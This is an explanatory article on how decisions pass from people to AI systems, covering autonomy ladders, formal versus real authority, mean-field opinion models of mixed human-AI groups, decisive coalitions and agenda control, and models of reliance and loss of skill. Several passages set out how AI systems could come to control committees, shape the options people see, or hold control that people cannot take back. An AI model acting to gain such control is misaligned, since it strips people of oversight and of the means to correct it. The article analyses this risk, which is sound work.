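# Gradual and abrupt transfer of decisions from people to AI systems

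## What it means to hand over a decision, and what would count as a threshold

Decisions that people used to make are passing to AI systems in software development, research, medicine, transport and public administration. The usual word for this is delegation, which means letting an AI system make a decision that a person made before or would otherwise make. Apollo Research, a firm that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, uses "AI Handoff" in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) for the large-scale version, in which humans give up significant decision-making power.

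The share of decisions that AI systems make may grow in small steps, each of which people can inspect and undo. Or it may change little for a long time and then jump when the systems reach some level of capability or cost. Testing either claim requires first defining what counts as handing over a decision, and that definition is not obvious.

### One decision, five stages

Take a patient with a bulge in the aorta, the main artery from the heart. The bulge may burst without surgery, but surgery is also dangerous, so someone has to decide whether to operate. Suppose the hospital brings in AI software.

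At first the software only informs: it marks the bulge on the scan, or works out a score for the risk of rupture. Next it recommends a repair, and the surgeon agrees or doesn't and makes the booking herself. At the third stage it acts after approval, so that one click from her books the operating theatre. At the fourth it acts subject to veto: it announces the booking and goes ahead at six o'clock unless she stops it. At the last stage it acts alone, and she learns of the operation from the day's list. (The software need not hold the scalpel at any stage. Whether to operate is a separate matter from who does the cutting.)

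Engineers have drawn ladders like this since the 1970s. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan (2014) gave a nine-step version for pilots and air traffic controllers, and remarked that staying "in the loop" is not a yes-or-no matter. Some records of deployed systems grade the same progression on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes American doctors use to report their services, has a ladder for medical software. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts the software by what its output does in the care of a patient. The ladders correspond roughly as follows.

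| Stage | The patient with the bulge | Sheridan's steps | AMA category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Software marks the scan or scores the risk | 2–3: lists or ranks options | Assistive (data), augmentative (scores) |
| Recommends | Software advises repair; the surgeon books | 4: recommends one option | Autonomous, Level I |
| Acts after approval | The surgeon clicks, software books | 5: executes if the human approves | No separate category |
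| Acts subject to veto | Software books at six unless she objects | 6: limited time for a veto | Autonomous, Level II |
| Acts alone | She reads it on the list | 7–9: executes, and may or may not inform | Autonomous, Level III, with a doctor reviewing performance |

Moving from approval to veto changes what happens when the surgeon doesn't respond. If she is busy or asleep, nothing happens under the approval arrangement, but under the veto arrangement the patient is booked for surgery. At this step she starts to lose decision authority, the power to turn a recommendation into an action.

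The levels are harder to tell apart in practice than in a table. After four years of applications, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, applicants and reviewers still wanted clearer boundaries between the categories, above all between assistive and augmentative software. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) raises a more fundamental objection to ranking systems on a single scale. It treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, so more of one need not mean less of the other. A surgical robot automates fine movement and gives the surgeon finer control over the incision. The flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, took control away from pilots, and its makers left it out of the pilots' manual. Counting automated steps is therefore a poor way to measure how much people have handed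 over, which depends on who can still change the outcome of each decision.

### Who signs and who steers

The surgeon's signature may tell us little about that. Economists made the point about human organisations well before the current systems existed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a superior and a subordinate have several possible projects in front of them. The superior puts effort into finding out which ones pay, and succeeds with probability E; the subordinate succeeds with probability e. If she finds out, she picks her favourite and gains B. If she does not and he does, she approves his proposal, because choosing blind would be worse, and gains αB on average, where α measures how well their interests agree. Her payoff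 is

EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of her effort.

A little more checking is therefore worth B(1 − αe) to her. That is 0.7B with a middling adviser (e = 0.5, α = 0.6), but less than 0.15B with an excellent one whose interests are close to hers (e = 0.95, α = 0.9), so she checks less and is right to. If software takes the adviser's place and has an answer in 95% of cases, its proposals settle 19% of cases when the surgeon works out four in five herself. When she works out only one in five, they settle 76%, even though her right to decide is the same.

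The analogy has limits, since the subordinate in the model works harder when he expects to get his way and software does not. But the factors that Aghion and Tirole list as shifting real authority to subordinates, such as overload and urgency, are common in hospitals.

Software can also influence a decision earlier, by determining which options people see. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026), a paper on autonomous agents, separates authority over which admissible actions are shown from authority to act, and notes that the first can decide the outcome even where someone can veto every action. For our patient, the admissible actions might be open surgery, a stent threaded up from the groin, and another scan in six months. If the screen shows only the first two, the surgeon can refuse either one and still never consider waiting. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*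 (2026) extends the argument to schools, hospitals and welfare agencies, where a system that defines a proxy for need or merit helps determine which futures are available to people before anyone makes a final decision.

The hospital may not control the list either. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes "stacked delegation", in which an organisation relies on a model whose limits the vendor has already set in training. Park measures how far a model must move from its default before its recommendation flips. If the model favours an option 90% of the time, the required shift is about 0.51 nats (a unit of distance between probability distributions); at 99.9% it is about 2.76. In 20 two-option scenarios, the version of Meta's Llama with alignment training changed its recommendation much less readily than the version without it. The scenarios are constructed, and the evidence for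 closed commercial models is indirect, but the results make it plausible that local staff cannot always get a different answer by changing the prompt.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) proposes that a person's approval counts only if they can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the decision. Otherwise the approval risks becoming ceremonial. This framework is conceptual and has not been tried in working laboratories. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines delegation in a similar way, as adopting an AI system's output into a consequential decision with little independent verification or deliberation. By that standard, a surgeon who signs every AI recommendation unread has already delegated. It is unknown how many people do this, because most of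 the studies the paper reviews record intentions, adoption or self-reported use, and few observe what people actually rely on.

There are two quantities to track: the share of decisions that people have formally handed over to AI systems, and the share that AI systems effectively settle. The second can rise while the first stays at zero.

### Four shapes of change

Draw a graph with AI capability along the bottom, from 0 to 100, and the share of decisions delegated up the side.

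Under steady change the graph is a straight line. Ten more points of capability bring ten more percent of decisions, wherever one starts.

If the share of decisions handed to AI follows an S-curve as capability rises, it grows slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. The share might be 12% at a capability of 40, 50% at 50 and 88% at 60. On a steeper curve, it could rise from 12% to 88% between capabilities of 48 and 52. The steeper curve is still continuous, so if capability stayed at 50, people would keep making half the decisions.

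In a jump, the line runs along the bottom up to 50 and then resumes near the top, with no level in between where it can settle. A hospital that always buys the cheaper reading of a scan behaves this way. It switches every scan when the prices cross, and switches back if they cross back. Anyone who measured only at 40 and 60 could not tell this graph from the steeper S-curve.

The last shape is a tipping point with hysteresis, which is easier to see in an example outside hospitals. Thirty parents at a school share news through a messaging app. A rival app is just as good, and each parent wants to use whichever app most of the others use. If six of them try the rival, they find it empty and drift back, but if twenty try it, the remaining ten follow. The group shows bistability, meaning that under the same conditions it can settle with everyone on the old app or everyone on the new one, depending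 on its history. The basin boundary, here fifteen parents, separates the starting points that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other. The critical mass is the share that must move before the rest follow, here just over half.

Suppose the old app introduces a fee and keeps raising it. The boundary falls to ten parents, then to four, but nobody moves because nobody has gone first. Another small increase takes it to zero. One parent leaves, which gives the next a reason to leave, and soon all thirty have gone. A tipping point is a threshold of this kind, past which feedback continues the change without any further push. The company then scraps the fee and the boundary returns to fifteen, but all thirty parents stay on the new app. This is an example of hysteresis, in which restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state.

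This shape needs two lines on the graph. The low line starts at the left and ends at a capability of, say, 70, where the system climbs to the high line. The high line extends left as far as 40. Between 40 and 70 both lines exist, and a dashed line slopes down between them to mark the basin boundary. At a capability of 55, one hospital could delegate almost nothing and another almost everything, even though they use identical software.

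A threshold is a value of some quantity at which the allocation of decisions changes sharply, so the term covers both of the last two shapes. An abrupt transition is a large change in who decides, produced by a small change in conditions. Neither definition depends on how quickly the change happens. If capability went from 0 to 100 in a single year and decisions shifted to AI steadily as it rose, the change would feel like an upheaval to people living through it, but there would be no threshold.

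*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, separately from what the agent can do. It describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The same model, with the same tools, can work under any of them. The height of the curve therefore depends on people's choices and the pressures on those choices, and is not fixed by the capability on the horizontal axis.

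### Why the shape matters, and for whom

In *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (2022), Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey use a model from statistical physics to study whether a mixed population of people and machines will react "smoothly or abruptly" as its share of machines grows. They reason that people can use feedback to improve the outcome if the change is smooth, but that an abrupt change could have irreversible consequences.

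That is broadly right, but it conflates how abrupt a change is with how hard it is to reverse. The hospital that follows the price of a scan can switch abruptly to AI and then switch back. A change is hard to reverse when there is hysteresis, meaning that restoring the earlier conditions doesn't undo it, and this can happen whether the change was abrupt or gradual. Gradual change can be corrected only if someone notices the errors in time and still has the means to act on them. A hospital could hand over 5% more of its decisions each year without difficulty and find after fifteen years that none of its surgeons could read the scans unaided.

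A survey of delegated decisions will also tend to miss the oldest and most complete cases. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, once proposed defining automation as a machine doing what a human operator used to do, and observed that a function that machines have taken over completely soon stops looking like automation. Few people, for example, would now list the lift among the machines that make decisions for them.

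Whether a handover is gradual or abrupt also depends on the scale at which we measure it. For a single decision about one patient, it is always abrupt, because either the surgeon or the software decides. Over a year, the same surgeon may hand over decisions gradually, giving up the routine cases and keeping the unusual ones. If a thousand hospitals each switch overnight, but at different levels of AI capability, the national shift is gradual. But if hospitals switch because others have, the whole country may switch abruptly even though no single hospital is especially eager. We can therefore infer very little from a threshold at one scale about whether there is one at the next scale up.

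Some thresholds are written down. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", issued by an outside body, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and its setting. Moving an agent's certificate from the approver level to the observer level could transfer thousands of decisions in a day with no change in the agent's capability. A hospital that lets software book every repair below a certain risk score has also set a threshold of this kind. The position of such a threshold is public before anyone reaches it, and whoever set it can move it.

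No one sets a threshold that arises from feedback. The parents never voted on fifteen and could not have looked the number up. People must infer where such a threshold lies from behaviour, it shifts as conditions change, and no one can repeal it. The two kinds of threshold can also interact. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent which needs only a simple approval to finish a risky task may be about as dangerous as one that needs none, so an agent can stay within the level on its certificate while holding more authority in practice. A permit can also let enough people adopt a system at once to push a group past its critical mass, and withdrawing the permit would not necessarily reverse the adoption.

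## Models of groups in which people and AI decide together

The parents in the messaging app example tipped because each of them wanted to be where the others were. The 2022 model by Contucci and colleagues assumes a similar influence among group members and uses mathematics from the study of magnetism. Physicists explain how iron becomes magnetic with the Ising model, which treats each atom as a small needle that points up or down and tends to line up with the others. Contucci and colleagues replace the needles with members of a group, some of them people and some AI systems, and up and down with yes and no. Their example of a question for the group is whether to operate on a patient, so the earlier case of the patient with the bulging aorta also fits this model.

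### The forces on an opinion

Each member's opinion σ is +1 for operating and −1 for not operating. One influence on it is the bias h, the member's own leaning. A surgeon who likes to operate has a positive h whatever her colleagues think. The pair coupling J between two members draws them towards agreement if it is positive and towards disagreement if it is negative.

The model includes a three-way coupling, K, on the reasoning that a bond among three people differs from the sum of the three bonds between pairs. It multiplies the three members' opinions, and a positive K favours combinations whose product is +1, which are three yeses, or one yes and two noes. A positive K therefore pushes the two doctors to agree with each other if the software's answer is yes, and to disagree if it is no. It is hard to think of a real committee that works like this. A positive K also treats the two answers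 differently, since it favours three yeses over three noes.

Adding up the forces over all members, pairs and triples gives every pattern of opinions a score:

score = Σ Kσᵢσⱼσₖ + Σ Jσᵢσⱼ + Σ hσᵢ

The probability of a pattern is proportional to e^score, so high-scoring patterns are the likeliest, but none is impossible. If all members influence each other equally, only the average opinion m matters. It runs from −1 (everyone says no) through 0 (an even split) to +1 (everyone says yes), and with couplings scaled to the size of the group the score per member is

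Km³/3 + Jm²/2 + hm.

Sheer numbers work against a high score. Ten members can split five to five in 252 ways, but they can be unanimous for yes in only one. The best-supported average is the one that maximises the score per member plus the logarithm of the number of such ways, also per member. At that maximum

m = tanh(Km² + Jm + h),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The right-hand side is the average opinion that members take up when the current average is m, so the equation picks out the averages that reproduce themselves.

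### A jump at 2.016, and an overlap that starts lower

With the biases and the pair coupling set to zero, the equation becomes m = tanh(Km²). An even split, m = 0, is a solution for every K. Any other solution satisfies K = artanh(m)/m², which gives the K needed for each nonzero average m.

| Average opinion m | Share saying yes | K needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 5.07 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 2.65 |
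| 0.6 | 80% | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 1.72 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 1.82 |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 2.03 |

The values in the right-hand column fall to a minimum of about 1.72 and then rise. For any K below that minimum, an even split is the only settled state. Each K above it appears twice. For example, when K is 2.016, the solutions are m ≈ 0.56 and m ≈ 0.95. The higher solution is a second locally stable state, in which about 97% of members say yes. The lower solution, at 78% yes, is the boundary above which a group moves toward near-unanimity and below which it moves toward an even split.

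Between 1.72 and 2.016 both states hold, but the even split has more support. At K ≈ 2.016 the two draw level, and beyond it the near-unanimous yes has more. This is the jump that Contucci and colleagues report, from m = 0 straight to m ≈ 0.95 with nothing in between. (There is a mirror-image jump to no at K ≈ −2.016.)

The published calculation contains no hysteresis, although the overlap suggests it. The calculation always selects the best-supported state, regardless of the group's previous state, so the jump comes at K = 2.016 whether K is rising or falling. History matters only if members adjust step by step from their current positions, which is an extra but natural assumption. Under that assumption, a group that has reached near-unanimity stays there until K drops below 1.72, well below the value at which it formed the stronger state.

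However large K becomes, an evenly split group never tips by itself, because three-way influence is weak when opinion is nearly balanced. Suppose K is 3 and the average has drifted to 0.2. The members' response is tanh(3 × 0.04), or about 0.12, which is below 0.2, so the group slides back towards zero. Something else has to push the group past the boundary beyond which it tips to yes. That boundary falls from 78% yes to 67% as K rises from 2.016 to 3, but it never reaches 50%.

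Raising the pair coupling J can move a group from an even split to near-unanimity. Contucci, Mingione and Osabutey (2023), in *Limit theorems for the cubic mean-field Ising model*, proved that without biases the even split is locally stable only while J is below 1. With the three-way coupling K fixed at 1, their condition implies that the near-unanimous state first appears at J ≈ 0.54. That state becomes better supported than the even split at about 0.61, but a group that adjusts step by step as J slowly rises stays evenly split until J reaches 1. The slightest lean towards yes then carries it to about 98% yes. If J then falls, the group stays near-unanimous until J reaches 0.54, which completes a hysteresis loop.

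These results describe very large groups, but committees are small. For ten members, the average opinion can be calculated exactly by adding up all 1,024 patterns of opinion. With J and h at zero, the expected average is 0.12 at K = 1, 0.26 at 1.5, 0.53 at 2, 0.81 at 2.5 and 0.94 at 3. It rises in a smooth S-curve, with no jump at the threshold of 2.016. The jump sharpens as the group grows, so the model is more informative about a profession or a large online platform than about a hospital board. Even in a huge group, the outcome exactly at the threshold is random. The weights that Contucci, Mingione and Osabutey derived give a 44% chance of an even split and a 56% chance of near-unanimity.

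*Phase diagram and fluctuations in the cubic mean field Ising model* (Can and Dang, 2026) maps the best-supported states for every combination of J, bias h and positive K. The combinations at which the group jumps form a surface with an edge. With no pair coupling, the paper's formula gives an edge at K ≈ 1.30 and h ≈ 0.23. No change of bias can produce a jump when K is below 1.30, but above that value a moderate bias can produce one well before K reaches 2.016.

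The group can also reach near-unanimity without a jump if the bias first rises above 0.23, K then passes 2.016, and the bias is then removed. In this model, then, the change between the same start and end states can be gradual or abrupt, depending partly on the order in which the pressures arrive.

### Adding the AI members

For a mixed group, let α be the share of members that are AI systems, and give each kind of member its own average opinion, m_A for the AI systems and m_H for the humans. Pair couplings now come in three kinds (AI–AI, AI–human, human–human) and three-way couplings in four, from three AI systems to three humans. The AI members settle where

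m_A = tanh[h_A + J_AA αm_A + J_AH (1−α)m_H + K_AAA α²m_A² + 2K_AAH α(1−α)m_A m_H + K_AHH (1−α)²m_H²].

The formula weights each influence on an AI member by how common its source is, so the opinion of the other AI systems counts in proportion to α, and a pair of humans counts in proportion to (1−α)². The equation for humans has the same form with the AI and human labels swapped. The overall average is αm_A + (1−α)m_H.

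If humans and AI systems have the same biases and the same couplings, the mix of the two, α, has no effect on the average opinion. Contucci and colleagues show this for the case where all four three-way couplings are equal. A rising share of AI systems can therefore cause a jump only if they differ from humans in their biases or in how strongly they influence others.

The threshold for α is easy to calculate when AI systems influence only each other, only in threes, and there are no biases. The equation becomes m_A = tanh(Kα²m_A²), which is the earlier equation with Kα² in place of K, so the jump occurs at Kα² = 2.016. The group must then be 71% AI when K = 4, 50% when K = 8, and 35% when K = 16.

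Contucci and colleagues find the same direction in their simulations of fuller versions. The AI share needed for a jump falls as the AI–AI–AI coupling rises, and also as the two mixed couplings rise together. For some settings, a very small share is enough. For others, the group jumps twice as α grows, first from no to undecided and then from undecided to yes. Stronger coupling among three humans raises the AI share needed for a jump.

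The resistance in that last result probably comes from the way the paper sets its biases, rather than from people sticking together. The paper chooses the opinion that each group would settle on if left alone, then calculates the bias that would produce it. A positive three-human coupling favours yes, as any positive K does, so a stronger coupling requires a stronger bias towards no to keep humans who lean towards no where they are. With fixed biases, a positive coupling should make a move from no to yes easier. The simulations therefore do not isolate the effect of human solidarity, and the result depends on a modelling choice that a hospital has no way to check.

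### From opinion to control

Contucci and colleagues acknowledge that their model is oversimplified. They chose it because they could solve it exactly, and they treat its probability rule as a working hypothesis. They note that real opinions may evolve by quite different rules and that the model leaves out time. A medical team in an emergency probably can't wait for its opinions to reach equilibrium, and new data keep arriving while its members talk.

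In the model, every member is also in contact with every other. That is reasonable for nine people round a table, but hospitals have departments, rotas and hierarchies, and a junior doctor may never speak to the people who choose the software. The jump is sharp only in large groups, where universal contact is least believable.

No one knows the value of K for a ward with two surgeons and a risk model, or therefore how close the ward is to a threshold. *The inverse problem beyond two-body interaction* (Contucci, Osabutey and Vernia, 2022) presents a method for estimating K, J and h, at least for a single population, from what an observer can record (the average opinion, how much it fluctuates and how lopsided the fluctuations are). The later work that Can and Dang review is mathematics and numerical testing, and none of it fits the model to a group of people and AI systems. Researchers have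 applied related models without the three-way term to real data, for instance on immigrant integration in Spain, so a fit is feasible in principle. Until someone makes one, the suggestion by Contucci and colleagues that institutions could rely on such models to set boundaries seems premature. Experiments are also needed to find out whether real groups have a critical mass at all.

The model's largest gap is that it represents opinion but not authority. In the paper, the threshold for α is the AI share at which human opinion loses its prevalence, and the discussion then turns to machines gaining "control prevalence". But the model has no votes, vetoes or signatures. In the special case above, with K = 8, the overall average jumps from 0 to about 0.48 when half the members are AI systems, although no human has changed their mind. If only the humans can book the operating theatre, this jump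 does not change what happens to the patient. The model can also understate AI control, since one AI system with the power to book operations may decide every case in a group where human opinion comfortably prevails.

### Who can carry a vote

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) start from the rules that turn opinions into decisions. Their report for RAND, an American policy research institute, draws on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual votes, preferences or judgements into collective decisions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

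The central idea is the decisive coalition, usually defined as a set of members who get their way whenever they all agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and whether their members are people or AI systems. They distinguish three ways people lose influence: disenfranchisement, in which fewer humans take part in decisions; AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the deciding group; and agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach the human deciders.

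In a hospital committee of nine that decides by majority, any five members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions. If the hospital replaces the members with AI systems one at a time, each replacement disenfranchises a person and enfranchises an AI system.

| AI seats | All-human coalitions of five | Humans who must agree to win alone | How often a united AI bloc is on the winning side |
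|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 5 of 9 | – |
| 1 | 56 | 5 of 8 | 64% |
| 2 | 21 | 5 of 7 | 77% |
| 3 | 6 | 5 of 6 | 89% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 of 5 | 97% |
| 5 | 0 | Impossible | 100% |

Humans can carry a vote alone until the fifth replacement. The voting rule sets this threshold, which does not depend on capability. But the second column shows that humans lose most of their ways to win alone early on. The first replacement removes 70 of the 126 combinations of five humans who could win without help.

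The percentages in the last column apply if the AI systems always vote alike, as they might if the hospital bought them all from one vendor, and each human votes as if by tossing a coin. A single member is then on the winning side 64% of the time. Four AI systems voting together are on the winning side 97% of the time, because they need only one human to join them, so the fifth replacement barely changes this percentage. In this committee, who is able to decide changes abruptly, while who usually decides changes gradually.

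The counting takes opinions as given, and the physics model could help account for how members influence one another. With four AI seats, the humans can still win alone, but only if all five agree, and any influence the AI members have on even one human makes that less likely. The practical threshold is therefore lower than the formal one of five AI seats.

The routes also differ in how fast they work. If the hospital adds AI seats without removing anyone, the nine humans can still win a vote on their own alongside eight AI members, but not nine. If it only abolishes seats, the remaining humans keep full control. AI systems may also join a coalition without holding a seat. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux speaks of AI systems "effectively" becoming members of the deciding group. If five of the nine humans always voted as the software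 advised, its advice would decide every vote, although the minutes would still list nine human members.

### Choosing what gets voted on

Controlling a group's agenda does not require replacing any of its members. Suppose all nine members are human and think for themselves, and they can fund only one of a scanner, more nurses or a new clinic. Three members rank the options scanner, nurses, clinic. Another three rank them nurses, clinic, scanner, and the last three rank them clinic, scanner, nurses. In votes between two options, the scanner beats the nurses, the nurses beat the clinic, and the clinic beats the scanner, each by six to three.

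The committee decides such matters in two rounds of voting, and software sets the order of the votes. If the first vote is between the scanner and the nurses, the scanner wins but then loses to the clinic. If the first vote is between the nurses and the clinic, the scanner wins the second round. If it is between the clinic and the scanner, the nurses win the second round. The software can therefore produce any of the three results without having a vote. All 126 coalitions still consist only of people, so counting seats would show no change.

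This depends on preferences that run in a circle. An option that beats each of the others in a straight vote will win in any order, provided it is on the list. Leaving that option off the list, as with the surgeon whose screen never offered waiting, works whatever the preferences are, which is why Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes. An obvious remedy is to let any member add an option from the floor, but this helps only if somebody on the committee knows enough to think of one.

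Boudreaux goes further and expects a threshold at which AI has shaped every option people see, so that humans are no longer in charge. The voting arithmetic doesn't establish this. "Shaped" can mean anything from correcting the spelling on a list to deciding what goes on it, and a committee that receives every option through software could still reject the list and ask for another. How often AI systems control the options closely enough to decide an outcome has to be measured, and Boudreaux wants to track it through trends such as how often people override AI recommendations.

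### Why the seats might not come back

The formal end state in Moon and Boudreaux is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. This condition alone is too broad, because it also fits a human jury that must be unanimous, where only the whole jury can decide. A jury of twelve people and a block of twelve AI systems have the same mathematical structure, so the condition indicates a loss of human agency only when combined with the third measure, the make-up of the coalition.

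Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave such a state. AI systems would hold control, so they would have to agree to give it back. By then, people might have lost the skill to take over. And removing systems embedded in many decision processes would be costly and complicated.

Only the need for AI consent follows from the coalitions themselves, and only if the committee decides on its own membership. In that case, after the fifth replacement, a motion to restore the human seats needs at least one AI vote. If the hospital's owners appoint the committee, they can reverse the change immediately. So for this kind of irreversibility, the committee's composition matters less than who controls appointments to it, and whether AI systems also have a decisive say in those appointments.

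Loss of human skill and the difficulty of removing AI systems don't depend on coalitions. Both can build up while people hold all nine seats and vote freely, and neither has a natural threshold like the fifth replacement, which gives AI members a majority. Owners who dismiss five AI members overnight still have to find five people who can do the work. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess such effects when institutions deploy new models.

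## Models of reliance and loss of skill

Feedback between skill and reliance could create a threshold in a profession's loss of skill, even though no single moment marks that loss the way one appointment ends a committee's human majority.

A junior doctor might read scans for bulging aortas with software that reads them slightly better than she does. If she passes it some of her scans, her results improve. But she reads fewer scans herself, so she learns less from her mistakes and starts to forget what she knew. The software has not changed, but its advantage over her has grown, so she passes it more scans.

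The strength of each link determines whether this loop dies out or continues until she reads no scans. Two groups of researchers wrote equations for the loop in 2026. Both found a tipping point, but they disagree about whether it occurs at a particular level of AI capability.

### Two equations for one doctor

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe a person by two numbers between 0 and 1. Skill, θ, is how well she does the task alone, with 1 for perfect. Delegation, p, is the share of tasks she passes to the AI, which has a constant skill of its own, θₐ. The two numbers change over time according to

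dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

In the first equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning, which grows with the share of tasks she does herself and with how much she still has to learn. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates and with how much skill she has. Δ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near either end.

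In the second equation, (1 − θ)² is her expected error and (1 − θₐ)² is the AI's. She increases her delegation while her error is larger than the AI's and reduces it while her error is smaller. How fast she responds depends on κ.

### Fixed and adaptive delegation

Suppose first that the hospital sends every fifth scan to the software regardless of the results, so p is fixed at 0.2. With Δ = 2, the doctor's skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), or 0.67. Her starting level, whether 0.3 or 0.9, doesn't affect this result, because a novice has a lot to learn and little to forget, while an expert has the reverse. If the hospital sends 40% of scans, her skill settles at 0.43 instead. Skill declines smoothly as the share rises and recovers if the hospital lowers it again.

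Now let her choose p by comparing results. A balance still exists, but it has to meet two conditions. Her skill must equal the AI's, or she would have a reason to change how much she delegates. And she must delegate exactly the share that holds her skill at that level. Both conditions hold only at

θ = θₐ, p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − (1 − Δ)θₐ).

With Δ = 2, the balance is at p = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 for an AI of skill 0.5 and at p = 0.2/1.8 = 1/9 for an AI of skill 0.8.

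This balance is a saddle, meaning that some paths lead towards it but almost any disturbance sends the system away. If a bad week takes her skill just below the AI's, she delegates more, which lowers her skill further. A good week that takes it just above has the opposite effect. Under fixed delegation, her skill drifts back to its earlier level after a bad week, because the drop doesn't lead her to delegate more. When delegation adapts, the only stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation.

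The saddle lies on the basin boundary between those outcomes, a curve that rises with skill. Solving the equations numerically for Δ = 2 and κ = 3, the paper's default values, gives the share of tasks above which a person ends up fully dependent.

| Her skill at the start | Tipping share, AI skill 0.5 | Tipping share, AI skill 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | under 1% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3% |
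| 0.6 | 43% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 11% |

Novices are most at risk, since even a little delegation is enough to stop them learning. But people who are more skilled than the AI are also at risk. A doctor of skill 0.6 who delegates half her scans to software of skill 0.5 gets worse results than she would alone, and she starts to delegate less. But her skill falls faster than her reliance, and it drops below 0.5 before she has cut back enough.

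### Why better AI makes the trap larger

Each tipping share in the table is much lower for the better AI, for two reasons. A person has to be more skilled to outperform the better AI, so she keeps increasing her reliance over a wider range of skill. Maintaining that higher level of skill also takes more practice, so she can delegate less without falling below it. A doctor of skill 0.6 who delegates 20% of her scans eventually becomes an independent expert if the software's skill is 0.5, but loses her skill entirely if it is 0.8.

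Huang and Vishnoi prove the stronger result that anyone who delegates at least a little, however skilled, will tip into dependence at some level of AI skill below perfection. That level differs from person to person, so if AI improved steadily, it would tip the weakest and most reliant doctors first and the best ones last. The average skill of the profession could then decline quite smoothly, as in the earlier case of hospitals that each switch overnight but at different levels of AI capability.

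### Gains first, losses later

Suppose the doctor starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her scans to software with a skill of 0.5. Without the software, her expected error is 0.36. With it, the expected error is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.33, so her work improves at once. If the software had a skill of 0.8, theExpected error would be about 0.26.

Later on, the relevant comparison is with the skill the doctor would have developed without the software. On her own, she would reach a skill of 0.5 after 0.74 units of the model's time and 0.8 after 5.1 units. From those points at the latest, her results are worse than they would have been without any AI. The better software can therefore hide the loss for up to seven times as long. A hospital that only compares this year's error rate with last year's could go on recording a success, because nobody sees how she would have performed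 without the software.

This result depends on the model's assumption that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any AI that still makes mistakes. Real doctors level off before then. If they level off below the AI, the patients of a fully dependent doctor get better readings than those of an independent one, for as long as the software works. But the hospital loses the ability to check the software or do without it, and an error rate measured with the software switched on doesn't measure either ability.

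### How much depends on the details

Huang and Vishnoi vary their model in several ways, and it keeps two stable outcomes in nearly all of them. They let the AI's performance vary from task to task, add noise to the person's judgement of it, and split skill into two parts. If people overestimate the AI, a wider range of starting points leads to dependence. If people learn something by studying the AI's answers, they keep more skill in the dependent outcome. For example, skill settles at 0.4 instead of zero when this learning is as strong as forgetting and the AI's skill is 0.8. The loop disappears only when the AI's output is always exactly as good as the user's own, because delegating then brings no gain.

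Most of these checks are simulations, and all of them assume the loop, so it isn't surprising that its consequences persist. Two other assumptions seem to matter more.

One assumption in the main analysis is that a person's skill falls to zero without practice. The general version of the equations allows it to fall to a higher default level instead. If that default is 0.4, with Δ = 2 and an AI of skill 0.5, the balance moves from a delegation of 1/3 to about 0.71. If the default is as high as the AI's skill, there is no trap.

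The other assumption is that people don't choose which tasks to delegate by how well the AI does them. The doctor in the model delegates a share of comparable scans, and even in the version where the AI's performance is uneven, she doesn't pick out the ones it reads well. This is why she always ends up delegating everything or nothing. A real doctor might keep the difficult scans indefinitely and delegate the rest, but the model has no stable outcome like that.

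### A threshold at 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, apply a similar loop to a whole society and claim to find the AI capability at which it collapses. H is human capability, D is delegation and K is the capability of the AI, all as fractions of full human competence:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄.

A person's capability grows through practice at rate α and fades through delegation at rate β. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows some relearning even from zero capability. People delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are, with sensitivity γ, and when average delegation D̄ is higher, with δ as the strength of this social pressure.

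They then simulated 100 people with some random variation, for 200 steps, at 50 values of K from 0.50 to 0.99. Each person started with a capability of about 0.8 and a delegation of about 0.1. The average capability at the end was as follows.

| AI capability K | Human capability H |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

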